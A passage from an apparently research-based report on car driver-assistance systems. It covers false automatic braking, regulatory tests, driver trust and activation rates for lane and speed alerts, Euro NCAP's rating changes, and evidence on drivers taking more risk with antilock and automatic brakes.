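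The Daimler trucks have the most serious record relative to the number of reports, with 24 crashes in 347 reports, one of them fatal. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false interventions were very brief and slowed the truck by only about 5 mph. Even if that is true, the rest could account for the crashes.

EVMagz reports that NHTSA closed its investigation of 6,971 Fisker Ocean SUVs without a recall after the bankrupt manufacturer stopped providing information. When it closed this investigation and the Tesla one, the agency said it had not ruled out a safety defect.

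### Why complaint counts are not rates

The rate of false braking is the number of false interventions divided by the miles driven, and complaints provide neither number. The number of complaints depends on how many cars are on the road, how far people drive them, how often the cars brake falsely, and how many drivers report it.

The Tesla case shows how much the last factor matters. Owners sent 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, but Tesla's records contained 25,731 reports. The owners' complaints covered less than 5% of the affected cars that the agency eventually learned about, and many other drivers may have told nobody.

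Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints as of February 2022, when the agency opened the case. Less than three months later, NHTSA (2022) put the number at 758 in a letter to Tesla. The cars are very unlikely to have become twice as bad in that time. According to the closing document, complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

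Dividing reports by the number of vehicles doesn't make the Tesla and Volkswagen figures fully comparable. The rate is 37 reports per 1,000 vehicles for Tesla and about 2 for Volkswagen, but cruise control can run for hours and has many more chances to brake falsely than an emergency system. Manufacturers may also differ in how thoroughly they record complaints.

A rough calculation shows that the Honda complaints are compatible with either very rare false braking or fairly common false braking that few people report. If 3 million cars each travel 12,000 miles a year, they cover 36 billion miles. At the rate that Flannagan and colleagues measured in Cadillacs, the cars would brake automatically about 3.7 million times a year. If one in a thousand of those interventions were false, there would be 3,700 false interventions a year, nearly three times the number of complaints that owners sent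 to NHTSA over several years.

The Daimler case has a better comparison because the company offered several braking systems on trucks of the same model and year. NHTSA found similar failure rates for the three versions of Detroit Assurance but a significantly lower claim rate for a fourth system, Wabco OnGuard. Trucking companies with different systems might differ in how they use their trucks or how readily they report problems. But the result suggests that much of the false braking comes from the design of particular systems and is avoidable.

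### Tests for false braking

The American standard, FMVSS 127, includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car crosses a steel trench plate at 80 km/h. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

These tests are rather easy to pass. A car that slows by 10 mph in two seconds decelerates at about 0.23 g, just below the limit, and some Tesla owners complained about braking roughly that hard. The tests also include no shadows, overpasses or bends.

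UN Regulation No. 152 relies more on assessing the system's design. When no collision is imminent, manufacturers must minimize warnings and avoid emergency braking, and examiners check this against a list of traffic scenarios. These include turning in front of an oncoming car that has stopped at a junction, following a car that turns off, passing a stationary object on a bend, and changing lanes at roadworks. The list covers more of the situations in which a car can misjudge the driver's path, but it cannot cover everything a car will meet over years of driving.

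UN regulators are reconsidering Regulation 152, their rule on automatic emergency braking. France submitted the summary of a January 2026 meeting about reliability, and GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Meeting on Information Sharing to Improve AEBS Reliability* (2026) links it to a proposal to revise the regulation. A new working group, whose task includes reviewing existing rules and data, scheduled its first session for April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*.

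Carmakers say that the American rule will lead to more false braking (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). Their concern follows from the requirement to avoid all contact in the tests. A car travelling at 60 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared has to start braking about 1.04 seconds before the predicted impact to avoid hitting a stationary car. If it may still hit the other car at 35 km/h, as the original UN text allowed, it can wait until 0.69 seconds before the predicted impact. The stricter rule therefore makes the car decide about a third of a second earlier, when it has less evidence.

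Carmakers have a financial interest in a weaker rule, but this part of their argument is sound, although it does not show how large the increase would be. Better sensors could make up for the lost third of a second, and earlier braking also prevents crashes that later braking would only make less severe. But the rule's tests for false braking are a weak safeguard, because a manufacturer could make its system brake much more readily and still pass both.

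In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the manufacturers' petitions for changes but kept the no-contact requirement. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule, though it called automatic braking "a game-changing safety technology" (*Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). The case was on hold in March 2026 while the government prepared amendments to the rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The amendments would give carmakers two more years, but the September 2029 deadline remains in force unless they are adopted.

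### Trust after a false intervention

A direct comparison would expose similar drivers to the same mistake, with a beep for one group and braking for the other, and then measure their trust. In the simulator experiments of Inagaki and Itoh and of Muslim and Itoh, the cars never intervened without cause, so these experiments cannot show whether one false intervention damages trust as much as one false warning or as much as fifty false warnings.

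A false intervention may reduce trust more than a false warning does. Automatic braking is rare, and a driver whose first experience of it is a mistake has only seen the system fail. Drivers also feel the mistake physically, and it may frighten them. But a driver may forgive a single odd event, especially if the cause is easy to see. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study kept their trust in a system whose unneeded warnings made sense to them, though those warnings did not put anyone in danger.

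False braking can destroy a driver's trust. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* quotes a woman who switches off emergency braking every time she uses her car, after repeated visits to the dealer failed to solve the problem. A Facebook group for affected French drivers has about 3,000 members. People who join such a group or a lawsuit have probably had worse experiences than most, so these cases don't show how often false braking destroys trust.

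Drivers who keep the system on may instead learn to overrule it. After several false interventions, a driver could start pressing the accelerator whenever the car brakes unexpectedly, and so cancel an intervention that was needed. This would be a cry-wolf effect for automatic braking. The Tesla complaints show that drivers use the accelerator to stop false braking by cruise control, but not that they do the same in a real emergency. Tesla's emergency braking comes with audible and visual warnings, which may help drivers distinguish it from braking by cruise control.

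## Stated trust and whether drivers leave the systems on

A driver who is tired of needless beeps or braking can often switch the system off. The evidence only partly supports the idea that drivers switch off the systems they distrust and keep the ones they trust. In one survey, drivers gave their lowest trust ratings to a system that steers. Yet cars that can steer back into their lane are more likely to have the lane system on than cars that can only warn.

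### How much drivers say they trust each system

In 2016, IIHS lent an Audi Q7, a Honda Civic, an Infiniti QX60 and a Toyota Prius to 54 of its employees, most of them for several days at a time. The employees drove the cars 33,584 miles in total. Afterwards they rated each system on five statements from Jian's trust questionnaire, such as that it was dependable or that its actions would do harm. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −2 (strong distrust) to +2 (strong trust).

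| IIHS employees' ratings | What the system does | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist | Shows or warns of a vehicle in the next lane | 0.98 |
| Forward collision warning | Warns | 0.71 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls speed continuously | 0.67 |
| Lane departure warning | Warns | 0.53 |
| Active lane keeping | Helps steer continuously | 0.20 |

Even the best of these scores falls just short of plain agreement that the system deserves trust. The employees trusted active lane keeping significantly less than forward collision warning or adaptive cruise control. The difference between active lane keeping and lane departure warning just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

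Adaptive cruise control, which brakes by itself, scored almost the same as forward collision warning, so the ratings do not show that drivers trust warnings more than interventions in general. All four cars also had automatic emergency braking, but the employees did not rate it separately, so there is no score to compare with the warning's.

Trust in adaptive cruise control varied widely between carmakers, from 0.30 in the Honda, which many employees said changed speed late and harshly, to 0.93 in the Infiniti. That difference is almost twice the gap between the two lane systems. Active lane keeping was available only in the Audi and the Honda, so its low score may partly reflect those two designs.

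More frequent warnings did not clearly reduce trust. Employees reported a forward collision warning on 70% of the days they drove the Honda, compared with 10 to 18% for the other cars. They complained that the Honda's warning was too sensitive, but their trust in it was not significantly lower. This fits Lees and Lee's finding that drivers can tolerate unnecessary alarms if they understand them.

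People who work for a road safety institute may trust safety systems more than most drivers do, or judge them more strictly. The participants had also promised to keep the systems on, so it's impossible to tell from their ratings whether they would have switched off systems they distrusted.

### What observers found switched on

To measure use, IIHS sent observers to dealerships to check the settings of cars that customers brought in for service. This method works only for systems that stay as the driver left them.

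In the summer of 2015, observers checked 265 Hondas that had both forward collision warning and lane departure warning. The collision warning was on in all but one, while the lane warning was on in 87, about a third. A larger study a year later covered 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. Lane systems were on in 51% of them, and other crash avoidance systems in at least 90%, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). Vehicles with lane departure prevention were 35% more likely to have the lane system on than those with only a warning.

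Cox and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 and found lane systems on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles. After adjusting for brand, age, mileage and drivers, they found that vehicles with prevention were 54% more likely to have the system on.

That 54% comes from only 22 vehicles that had lane departure warning alone. Twelve were Mazdas, and all of them had the system on, but so did 99% of the Mazdas with lane departure prevention, so we can learn almost nothing about the difference from Mazda owners. The other ten were Hyundais, and only one had the warning on, compared with 66% of the Hyundais that could also steer back. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but all ten came from a single dealership. The 2016 result is more reliable because more than half of the vehicles in that study could only warn.

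The choices of drivers whose cars offered both functions are more informative. In the table, "prevention on" includes cars that also warn.

| Cox and colleagues, cars with lane departure prevention | Number of cars | Everything off | Only the warning on | Prevention on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 325 | 22% | 42% | 35% |
| Honda | 374 | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Hyundai | 192 | 34% | 7% | 58% |
| Kia | 41 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
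| Mazda | 706 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| Volvo | 724 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| All | 2,362 | 13% | 11% | 76% |

Most drivers had prevention on, but Mazda and Volvo supplied about 60% of the cars. Across the other four brands, 49% had prevention on, 24% had only the warning on, and 27% had switched off both. More Ford drivers used the warning alone than used prevention. Mazda drivers are unlikely to trust automatic steering almost three times as often as Ford drivers do, so much of the variation must come from how the systems work and how the carmakers set them up.

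Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of brands also explains part of the rise in use from 51% to 87%. Part of the rise is real, though, because use also went up among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers when each brand was counted separately.

Data recorders from crashed Hondas suggest that cars' settings at the dealership are similar to their settings on the road. Just before the crash, front crash prevention was on in about twice as many cars as the lane systems were, which is close to the ratio observers found at dealerships in 2016.

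### Why a less trusted system can be on more often

The ratings and the observations mostly concern different systems. The employees gave their lowest score to active lane keeping, which assists continuously, while the observations in 2023 were of lane departure prevention. A driver feels every fault of a continuous system, and employees complained that active lane keeping lost track of the lane markings and that its steering was wrong or uncomfortable. Nobody asked them about brief corrections like those of lane departure prevention, which have far fewer chances to annoy drivers.

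A driver may also trust a lane departure warning to be correct but still find it tiresome. None of the five trust statements is about annoyance, which Cox and colleagues describe as a main reason for turning warnings off. The statements do cover harm, and a system that can turn the wheel could do more harm than one that beeps. A driver could therefore trust the warning more and still prefer the system that steers.

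Cox and colleagues draw on a model in which trust affects use indirectly, by changing how useful and easy to use a system seems. The model also includes whether the system does the task the way the driver expects. Each experience with the system then influences the driver's next decision about using it. If this is right, a driver who moderately distrusts a system might still leave it on if it is useful and rarely bothers them.

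Drivers also leave lane warnings on more often when the alert is a vibration rather than a sound. In the 2016 observations, the warnings were on in 54% of vehicles that used vibration and 46% of those that used sound. Flannagan and colleagues found a much bigger difference in a field test published in 2016. Drivers who could choose between a vibrating seat and a beep preferred the seat by nine to one. They also kept lane departure warning on twice as much as drivers of another vehicle that could only beep. The two vehicles may have differed in other ways, but the nine-to-one preference comes from drivers who had both options in the same car.

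In 2023, Hyundai and Kia, the two brands that mainly used sound for alerts, had the lowest shares of lane systems switched on, at 63% and 56%. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) attributes part of the rise in use to the move from sound to vibration. The type of alert could also explain some of the apparent preference for prevention, since many of the older warning-only systems beeped.

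Drivers also use a system more when it is harder to turn off. In 2016, drivers could turn off nearly every lane system with one press of a button. The exception was the Volvo XC90, which required several steps in a menu, and its system was on in 86% of cars. In 2023, lane systems were on in 93% of cars with a menu and 81% of cars with a button. After adjusting for brand and other differences, Cox and colleagues estimate that a menu makes the system 15% more likely to be on. A menu doesn't improve the steering, so this part of the increase has nothing to do with trust.

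How well a system works probably also affects whether drivers leave it on. Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano (2018), in *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes*, had a driver let cars from four makers drift out of their lanes on a test route. The Volvo and Chevrolet systems, which more drivers had left on, steered earlier, and they more often kept the car from crossing the line by more than 35 centimetres. Drivers may well keep a system on when they can see that it works, but four makers are very few, and Volvo's high use could just as easily be due to the menu in the XC90.

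### Systems that are on whether or not drivers trust them

Automatic emergency braking has the highest activation rates, but they are the least informative about trust because few drivers can turn the system off permanently. Among the 293 cars where drivers could, the braking was on in 93%, only the warning was on in 3%, and both were off in 4%. All the cars with both off were Ford F-150 pickups, and 14% of the F-150 owners had disabled the system. Ford allows this because equipment on the front bumper, such as a snow plow, can interfere with the system, so even these owners may not distrust the braking.

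The warning-only setting in the Hyundais and Kias comes closest to offering drivers a real choice between a warning and automatic braking. Only about nine of 187 owners used it. This suggests that few owners object strongly to automatic braking, but it is weak evidence that they trust it. The braking was probably on when they bought the car, and at the rate Flannagan and colleagues later measured in Cadillacs, it would act only about once a year, so many owners will never have had a reason to look for the setting.

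Some drivers change their minds with experience. Among otherwise similar cars, the lane system was 2% less likely to be on for every additional 10,000 miles driven. The effect is small, but it is evidence against the idea that drivers simply need time to get used to these systems.

### Speed warnings and the power of the factory setting

The setting of a speed warning can depend heavily on the carmaker's choice. These systems, also known as intelligent speed assistance, find the speed limit with a camera, a map or both, and alert a driver who exceeds it. Some can also slow the car. In the American cars that Cox and colleagues observed, the systems only displayed the limit or gave a warning.

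A visual speed warning was on in 70% of 1,214 cars. Of the 763 cars that also had an audible warning, only 14% had it on. In an earlier IIHS survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible warning on.

Drivers who say they want a warning but leave it off may not have rejected it, because many of them may never have heard it. Most drivers seem to have kept the factory setting. According to its 2017 manual, Mazda's CX-5 came with the speed limit display on and the warning off, and 77% of the Mazdas in the study had that combination. Only 2% had the sound on. Honda delivered several models with the visual warning on, and it was on in 78% of Hondas, compared with 22% of Mazdas.

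Whether drivers accept a speeding alert also depends on its threshold. In the IIHS survey, 80% of drivers would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. The default threshold is zero, according to the Mazda and Honda manuals. A later alert can still reduce speeding. In an NHTSA study cited by Cox and colleagues, a sound at 8 mph over the limit significantly reduced the time drivers spent above that speed.

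However, a fixed allowance of 8 or 10 mph is dangerous on a residential street. Cox and colleagues suggest a percentage instead. A threshold of 11% would allow drivers to go about 8 mph over the limit on many interstates but less than 3 mph over where the limit is 25 mph. They also suggest starting with a visual alert and adding a sound only if the driver does not slow down, which European Union rules already allow.

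### What changes when the system switches back on

European rules make activation rates even harder to interpret. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union must have alerts for speeding, leaving the lane and fatigue. Delacroix (2026), in *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores*, reports that carmakers must make these alerts come back on for every trip, even if the driver turned them off on the previous one. An observer who started such a car would find the alerts on even if its owner turned them off every morning.

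Requiring a system to turn back on at every start can increase use without increasing trust, because drivers must repeat the effort of switching it off. Suppose switching it off takes effort *e* and spares the driver an annoyance *a* on each trip, minus the value of any protection they think they lose. If the setting lasts for the next *N* trips, switching off is worthwhile when *Na* > *e*, but if the system turns back on at every start, *a* alone must exceed *e*. For a driver who will make 1,000 trips, a system that turns back on can therefore be up to 1,000 times as annoying as one that stays off before it is worth switching off.

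The benefit shrinks if the carmaker reduces *e*. Renault and Dacia have a button that quickly restores the driver's preferred settings. TechRadar's *Sick of annoying car safety warning systems?* reports that many manufacturers have added shortcuts for turning the systems off. With a good shortcut, a driver who dislikes the alerts can turn them off in a second or two, but must do so on every trip. The systems stay on for people who forget or don't mind, which may be a reasonable compromise. Without a shortcut, some drivers will search through menus, possibly while the car is moving.

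### How many drivers say they switch systems off

Surveys can count drivers who switch systems off for a single trip, whom observers at dealerships would miss. The British consumer organisation Which? asked more than 1,500 drivers in 2025 and found that 54% turned off at least one of five main systems at least some of the time. Drivers most commonly turned off speed assistance (46%), according to Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars*. Lane keeping came next at 42%, and half of the drivers who turned it off said it was dangerous, annoying or distracting, according to GB News' *Drivers warn of 'terrifying' car features that make steering wheel 'suddenly spin'*.

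Other surveys give very different numbers. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports a survey of 1,350 British motorists that a car dealership group commissioned in summer 2026. Of those motorists, 21.3% said they disabled automatic emergency braking, and nearly 18% said they avoided lane keeping. In a survey by the road safety charity Brake, published in its *Choosing a new vehicle*, only 10.9% said they had switched off speed assistance.

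| Survey of British drivers | What drivers reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which? | Turn off speed assistance at least sometimes | 46% |
| Brake | Have switched off speed assistance | 10.9% |
| Which? | Turn off lane keeping at least sometimes | 42% |
| Carscoops | Avoid lane keeping | nearly 18% |
| Carscoops | Disable automatic emergency braking | 21.3% |

The two results for speed assistance differ by a factor of four. Brake's is the lower one, even though Brake asked whether drivers had ever switched the system off, which should if anything give a higher figure. Brake may have included drivers whose cars lack the system. These numbers are too inconsistent to support a precise estimate for any one system.

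The figure for automatic emergency braking is especially doubtful because it is higher than the same survey's figure for lane keeping, whereas observers in the United States consistently found lane keeping switched off more often. Some respondents may disable the braking on every trip, as the French driver in the previous section does, but others may have confused it with another system or remembered switching it off once.

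The high Which? figures do not necessarily contradict the American observations. If 42% of drivers turned lane keeping off on a quarter of their trips, it would still be on for almost 90% of all trips, close to the 87% that Cox and colleagues observed. The survey counts drivers as switching lane keeping off even if they do so only on narrow country roads and leave it on for the motorway, which may be a sensible way to use it.

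Drivers can also support assistance systems and still switch them off. In a survey by the windscreen repair company Autoglass, half of British drivers had deliberately turned off assistance systems at some point, but 85% supported the technology, according to CV Show News' *Study finds drivers switch off safety systems* (2025). A survey by Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for insurers, found that 23% of drivers considered the systems intrusive or distracting, and 39% believed they did not need the systems themselves but were pleased that other drivers had them, according to What Car?'s *Majority of UK drivers feel safer with driver assistance systems, research finds*.

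Distrust does seem to lead drivers to turn off speed assistance. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports that Thatcham found drivers disabling it after repeated inaccuracies. A camera can read a sign meant for a parallel road, and the driver can see at once that the displayed limit is wrong. Few other systems make mistakes that drivers can see so clearly or so often.

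### Euro NCAP's response

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, helped create the problem. According to Delacroix, the organisation now acknowledges that it used to give points for having alerts without properly checking whether they were useful. Carmakers advertise their Euro NCAP stars and design cars to earn them, although the ratings are not law.

Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings are meant to correct this. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that it would assess assistance systems in real-world driving as well as on the test track, and give points for lane systems that work smoothly and intuitively. It also checks on public roads whether the car displays the right speed limit. In its publication *Euro NCAP*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety campaign group, calls this essential for driver acceptance.

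Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) gives a carmaker three points if its lane system takes account of the driver's state. When the driver is watching the road, is unimpaired and steers in a way that suggests a deliberate maneuver, the car must withhold or greatly weaken its correction. It must return to full strength immediately if the driver becomes distracted or drowsy, and within a second if it can no longer determine the driver's state. It must also keep full strength whenever the car is heading for the edge of the road or for oncoming or overtaking traffic.

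This resembles the Delphi project that adapted warnings to the driver's attention, but applies to steering. It could remove many of the interventions that drivers find intrusive, because those tend to happen when the driver is steering on purpose. The exceptions for road edges and other traffic limit the harm if the car misjudges the driver.

The same rules give a system a full point for steering the car back and half a point for warning the driver in some of the harder tests, where a car drifts toward the edge of the road. The warning counts only if the driver can feel it, for example as a vibration in the steering wheel.

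Euro NCAP plans to go further in 2029 by penalising cars that are too intrusive, according to Baut (2026), in *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?*. Kim (2026), in *Finis les « bips » incessants au volant*, reports that Matthew Avery, Euro NCAP's director of strategic development, has said it will deduct points for lane systems that intrude too much and for driver monitoring that is far too sensitive. Avery compares drivers who switch off the alerts to people who disable their airbags or seat belts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to drivers, since airbags don't interrupt them several times a day as the alerts do.

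Penalties could also make the systems less protective. In CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani describes safety and comfort as "two conflicting goals" because a car that intervenes sooner is easier to insure but more annoying to drive. This seems to conflict with Reagan and colleagues' finding that drivers left on the lane systems that steered earlier. Both can be true if drivers welcome early steering when they are drifting and resent it when they are not. To distinguish the two cases, the car would have to monitor the driver. But driver monitoring produces its own alerts, and Avery already lists it among the systems that annoy people.

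## Whether drivers take more risk when they have these systems

A driver who leaves automatic braking on may start to follow other cars more closely because of it. The system then prevents fewer crashes than its engineers expected, even if it always works correctly. A driver with a collision warning may do the same, and a driver with adaptive cruise control may stop watching the road.

Drivers take more risk with these systems only if they notice that the system makes the car safer or easier to drive, expect the same help next time, and gain something by driving differently. The gain is usually easy to see. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* points out that drivers who speed up arrive sooner on every trip, but nobody can feel their risk of one kind of accident fall from once in 100 years to once in 150. Drivers can trade safety for time without consciously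 deciding to.

### How much of a safety gain drivers use up

The traffic safety researcher Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, compares the safety gain that engineers expect if nobody changes their driving with the gain that actually follows:

actual gain = (1 + *f*) × expected gain

The number *f* describes how people respond. The table shows how different values of *f* would change the effect of a measure that engineers expect to prevent 20% of crashes. These values are illustrative because the evidence is rarely good enough to calculate *f*.

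| *f* | Actual effect | An example that Evans places in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% fewer crashes | Protective beams inside car doors, which most drivers don't know about |
| −0.5 | 10% fewer | Studded tires, with which Swedish drivers took a curve faster but kept a larger margin against skidding |
| −1 | No change | Traffic signals, which changed the types of crashes but not their number |
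| −1.5 | 10% more | Painted crosswalks, where cars struck about twice as many pedestrians relative to the number crossing |

Evans also describes an experiment he did with Robert Herman, in which drivers decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. A car that could accelerate faster gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up about three quarters of it by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter.

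Evans concludes from many such cases that drivers respond to changes they can readily notice, such as better brakes or tires. Evans knows of no invisible safety change that produced a measurable response. People seem to respond little to equipment that only makes a crash less harmful. For laws that require seat belts, Evans puts *f* between −0.1 and 0.2.

Automatic emergency braking does not fit neatly into this pattern. It prevents crashes, as better brakes do, but most drivers hardly ever feel it work. Drivers hear warnings much more often, and they feel continuous assistance on every trip where they use it. If Evans is right, continuous assistance should change driving the most and emergency braking the least. (Evans does recall that his own greatest risk of a rear-end collision came as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake. But someone showing off a brake is hardly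 a typical driver.)

### Wilde's theory of a target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis theory. In *Safety Incentive Programmes* (2011) and a companion article on accident models, he argues that people have a target level of risk, which they accept in exchange for the benefits of driving. When the risk feels lower than their target, they drive faster or less carefully, and when it feels higher, they take more care.

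Wilde compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating then brings it back to the set temperature. Only a new setting changes the average temperature permanently. Similarly, better cars and roads should not permanently reduce accidents per hour of driving, because they don't change the level of risk drivers aim for. In Evans's terms, *f* would be about −1.

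Accidents per kilometre could still fall if this theory is right. If drivers use safer roads to travel twice as fast at the same risk per hour, they halve their risk per kilometre. Wilde accepts that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century but says that accidents per head of population did not.

One of Wilde's better examples is the switch from driving on the left to the right in Sweden and Iceland. Serious accidents fell sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend. Wilde attributes the return to drivers finding the roads less dangerous than they had feared. Wilde also cites a Finnish experiment that put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly chosen road sections and left 586 km without them. Drivers went faster in the dark on the sections with posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall.

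These examples show that drivers adapt, but not that they always return to the same level of risk. Evans thinks crash data refute the theory that they do. Deaths per kilometre on some American rural roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstates. Drivers on the rural roads would have to travel at less than a ninth of the speed for the risk per hour to be equal. Deaths per kilometre were also more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Evans adds that supporters of the theory reinterpreted it whenever observations contradicted it, until no observation could count against it.

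Evans's argument seems to refute the claim that drivers keep their actual risk constant. Drivers might still keep the risk they *feel* roughly constant, which Evans concedes but considers hard to test. Wilde's theory allows a lasting difference between actual and felt risk if people consistently misjudge the danger. So even under Wilde's theory, emergency braking could make driving permanently safer if drivers underestimate how much it helps them.

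Wilde concludes that rewards for safe driving work better than engineering. One German scheme paid truck and van drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault, and direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their earlier level. The result is a good argument for bonuses, but it doesn't show that better brakes are useless.

### What happened with antilock brakes

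Antilock brakes provide a historical test of whether drivers take more risk, because engineers expected large benefits from them and drivers could feel the difference. They keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance on slippery roads. Evans cites a German forecast that they would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes if every car had them.

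Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested Wilde's theory with taxi drivers in Munich. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes, so the two groups should have been about equally careful at the start. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, reviews a comparison of taxis with and without antilock brakes. The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply in curves, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of accident records, the two groups again had similar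 numbers of accidents, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

The changes in driving are good evidence of risk compensation, but it is less certain that they cancelled the whole benefit. A 10 to 15% reduction in accidents is hard to detect in a taxi fleet, because with 200 accidents in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10% in either direction. Evans also thinks that the crashes the brakes prevented were more severe than those they seemed to cause, which would mean the brakes still reduced harm. The later accident records do not support this, since they showed no difference in severity.

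Taxi drivers in Oslo also followed other cars more closely if they had antilock brakes. Researchers filmed taxis on the way to the airport and measured an average time headway of 2.2 seconds with the brakes and 2.8 seconds without. At 72 km/h, the difference of 0.6 seconds is 12 metres. To stop in 12 metres less, a taxi that could previously brake at 5 metres per second squared would have to brake at about 7.1. That increase is probably more than antilock brakes provide on a dry road, but even 2.2 seconds gives an attentive driver enough time to react. The study did not assign drivers to taxis at random, so those with antilock brakes may have been bolder drivers anyway.

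American studies of ordinary drivers found no increase in risk-taking with antilock brakes. NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, with the antilock brakes working in only one of the months. The brakes had no significant effect on any measure of how people drove. NHTSA's roadside study of speeds also found no evidence that drivers adapted to the brakes, and its researchers concluded that such adaptation was not happening in real driving.

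Experience with the brakes may explain the difference. A taxi driver on the road all day will sometimes brake hard enough to feel them work, while an ordinary driver may go a month without doing so. An experiment with 81 Canadians fits this explanation. Those who had been able to feel the extra control on a test track then drove faster through a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not. However, NHTSA used only six instrumented cars in its two-month study, so it could have missed a modest effect.

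Crash patterns can also look like risk compensation when they are not. Leonard Evans and Peter Gerrish found that on wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind could happen even if their drivers changed nothing, because a car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less time. On dry roads, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead. This suggests that their drivers followed more closely or drove faster, though the margin of error was 15 percentage points.

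### Inagaki's argument about emergency braking

If drivers respond to what they experience, they should adapt much less to emergency braking than to antilock brakes. Inagaki reached a similar conclusion by asking whether drivers would overtrust emergency braking and whether they would then act on that overtrust.

Drivers can overtrust a system by assuming that it will handle whatever comes next because it has handled everything so far, by not bothering to learn how it works, or by assuming that there is a good reason when it does something odd. Inagaki thinks such beliefs form easily with adaptive cruise control, which drivers watch every day, but less easily with emergency braking, which they rarely see.

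Inagaki accepts that people sometimes trust things without any evidence, so drivers could rely too much on automatic brakes even though the brakes rarely act. Inagaki's other reasons for doubting this are that relying on the brakes gains drivers nothing in the few seconds the brakes act and leaves no time to correct a mistake.

There is good evidence that cars with emergency braking rarely brake by themselves, since many of the Cadillacs in Flannagan and colleagues' field study never did. But this rarity also keeps drivers from finding out what the system cannot do. A driver who has only heard about emergency braking from a salesperson may expect it to stop the car in any situation, and will probably go years without seeing evidence otherwise.

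The premise that drivers gain nothing is weaker, because drivers who rely on automatic braking can benefit throughout the trip, even if it never activates.

The lack of time to correct a mistake makes overreliance dangerous, but it deters only drivers who think a mistake is likely. Inagaki's argument uses this lack of time as a premise and needs to cover drivers who overtrust the system. Those drivers expect the brakes to work, so the lack of time restrains them less than it restrains cautious drivers.

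### What drivers did with automatic brakes

Itoh, Fujiwara and Inagaki (2011), in *Driver Behavioral Changes through Interactions with an Automatic Brake System*, used a driving simulator to test whether drivers take more risk when they have automatic braking. They compared three designs. One braked hard at the last moment to avoid a collision, another started braking gently as soon as a collision seemed possible, and the third braked hard only once a collision was unavoidable, to reduce the damage.

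| Itoh and colleagues, type of automatic brake | Time headway | When drivers braked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and late, avoids the collision | Shorter | Later, if the car ahead slowed fairly gently |
| Gentle and early, avoids the collision | Shorter | No change |
| Hard, only reduces the damage | Shorter | No change |

Itoh and colleagues concluded that drivers did not become dangerously overreliant on any of the automatic brakes. How reassuring this is depends on how closely the drivers were already following the car ahead. Shortening the gap from 2.5 seconds to 2.2 makes little difference to an attentive driver, but shortening it from 1.2 seconds to 0.9 leaves less time than many drivers need to react.

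Drivers were right to expect help from the brakes that could avoid a collision, so following a little closer with those was not necessarily a mistake. Following closer is harder to justify with a brake that only softens a crash, which Japanese regulators had favored because they feared overreliance. Drivers in this experiment still followed more closely with that brake. They did not brake later with it, though they did with the hard brake that avoided collisions.

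The experiment did not closely match ordinary driving. Its drivers probably saw the automatic brakes work far more often than car owners do, which may have encouraged them to adapt. On the other hand, they could not get hurt, and they had little time to develop new habits. The result is evidence that drivers can adapt to emergency braking, but it is not a good estimate of how much they do.

### Relying on another driver's brakes

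People may even drive less carefully because they think another car has automatic braking. *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020) describes two simulator experiments, one with experienced drivers and one with novices. Participants drove a car with no assistance systems through intersections as another vehicle approached. The researchers varied how soon that vehicle would arrive and whether participants believed it had automatic emergency braking.

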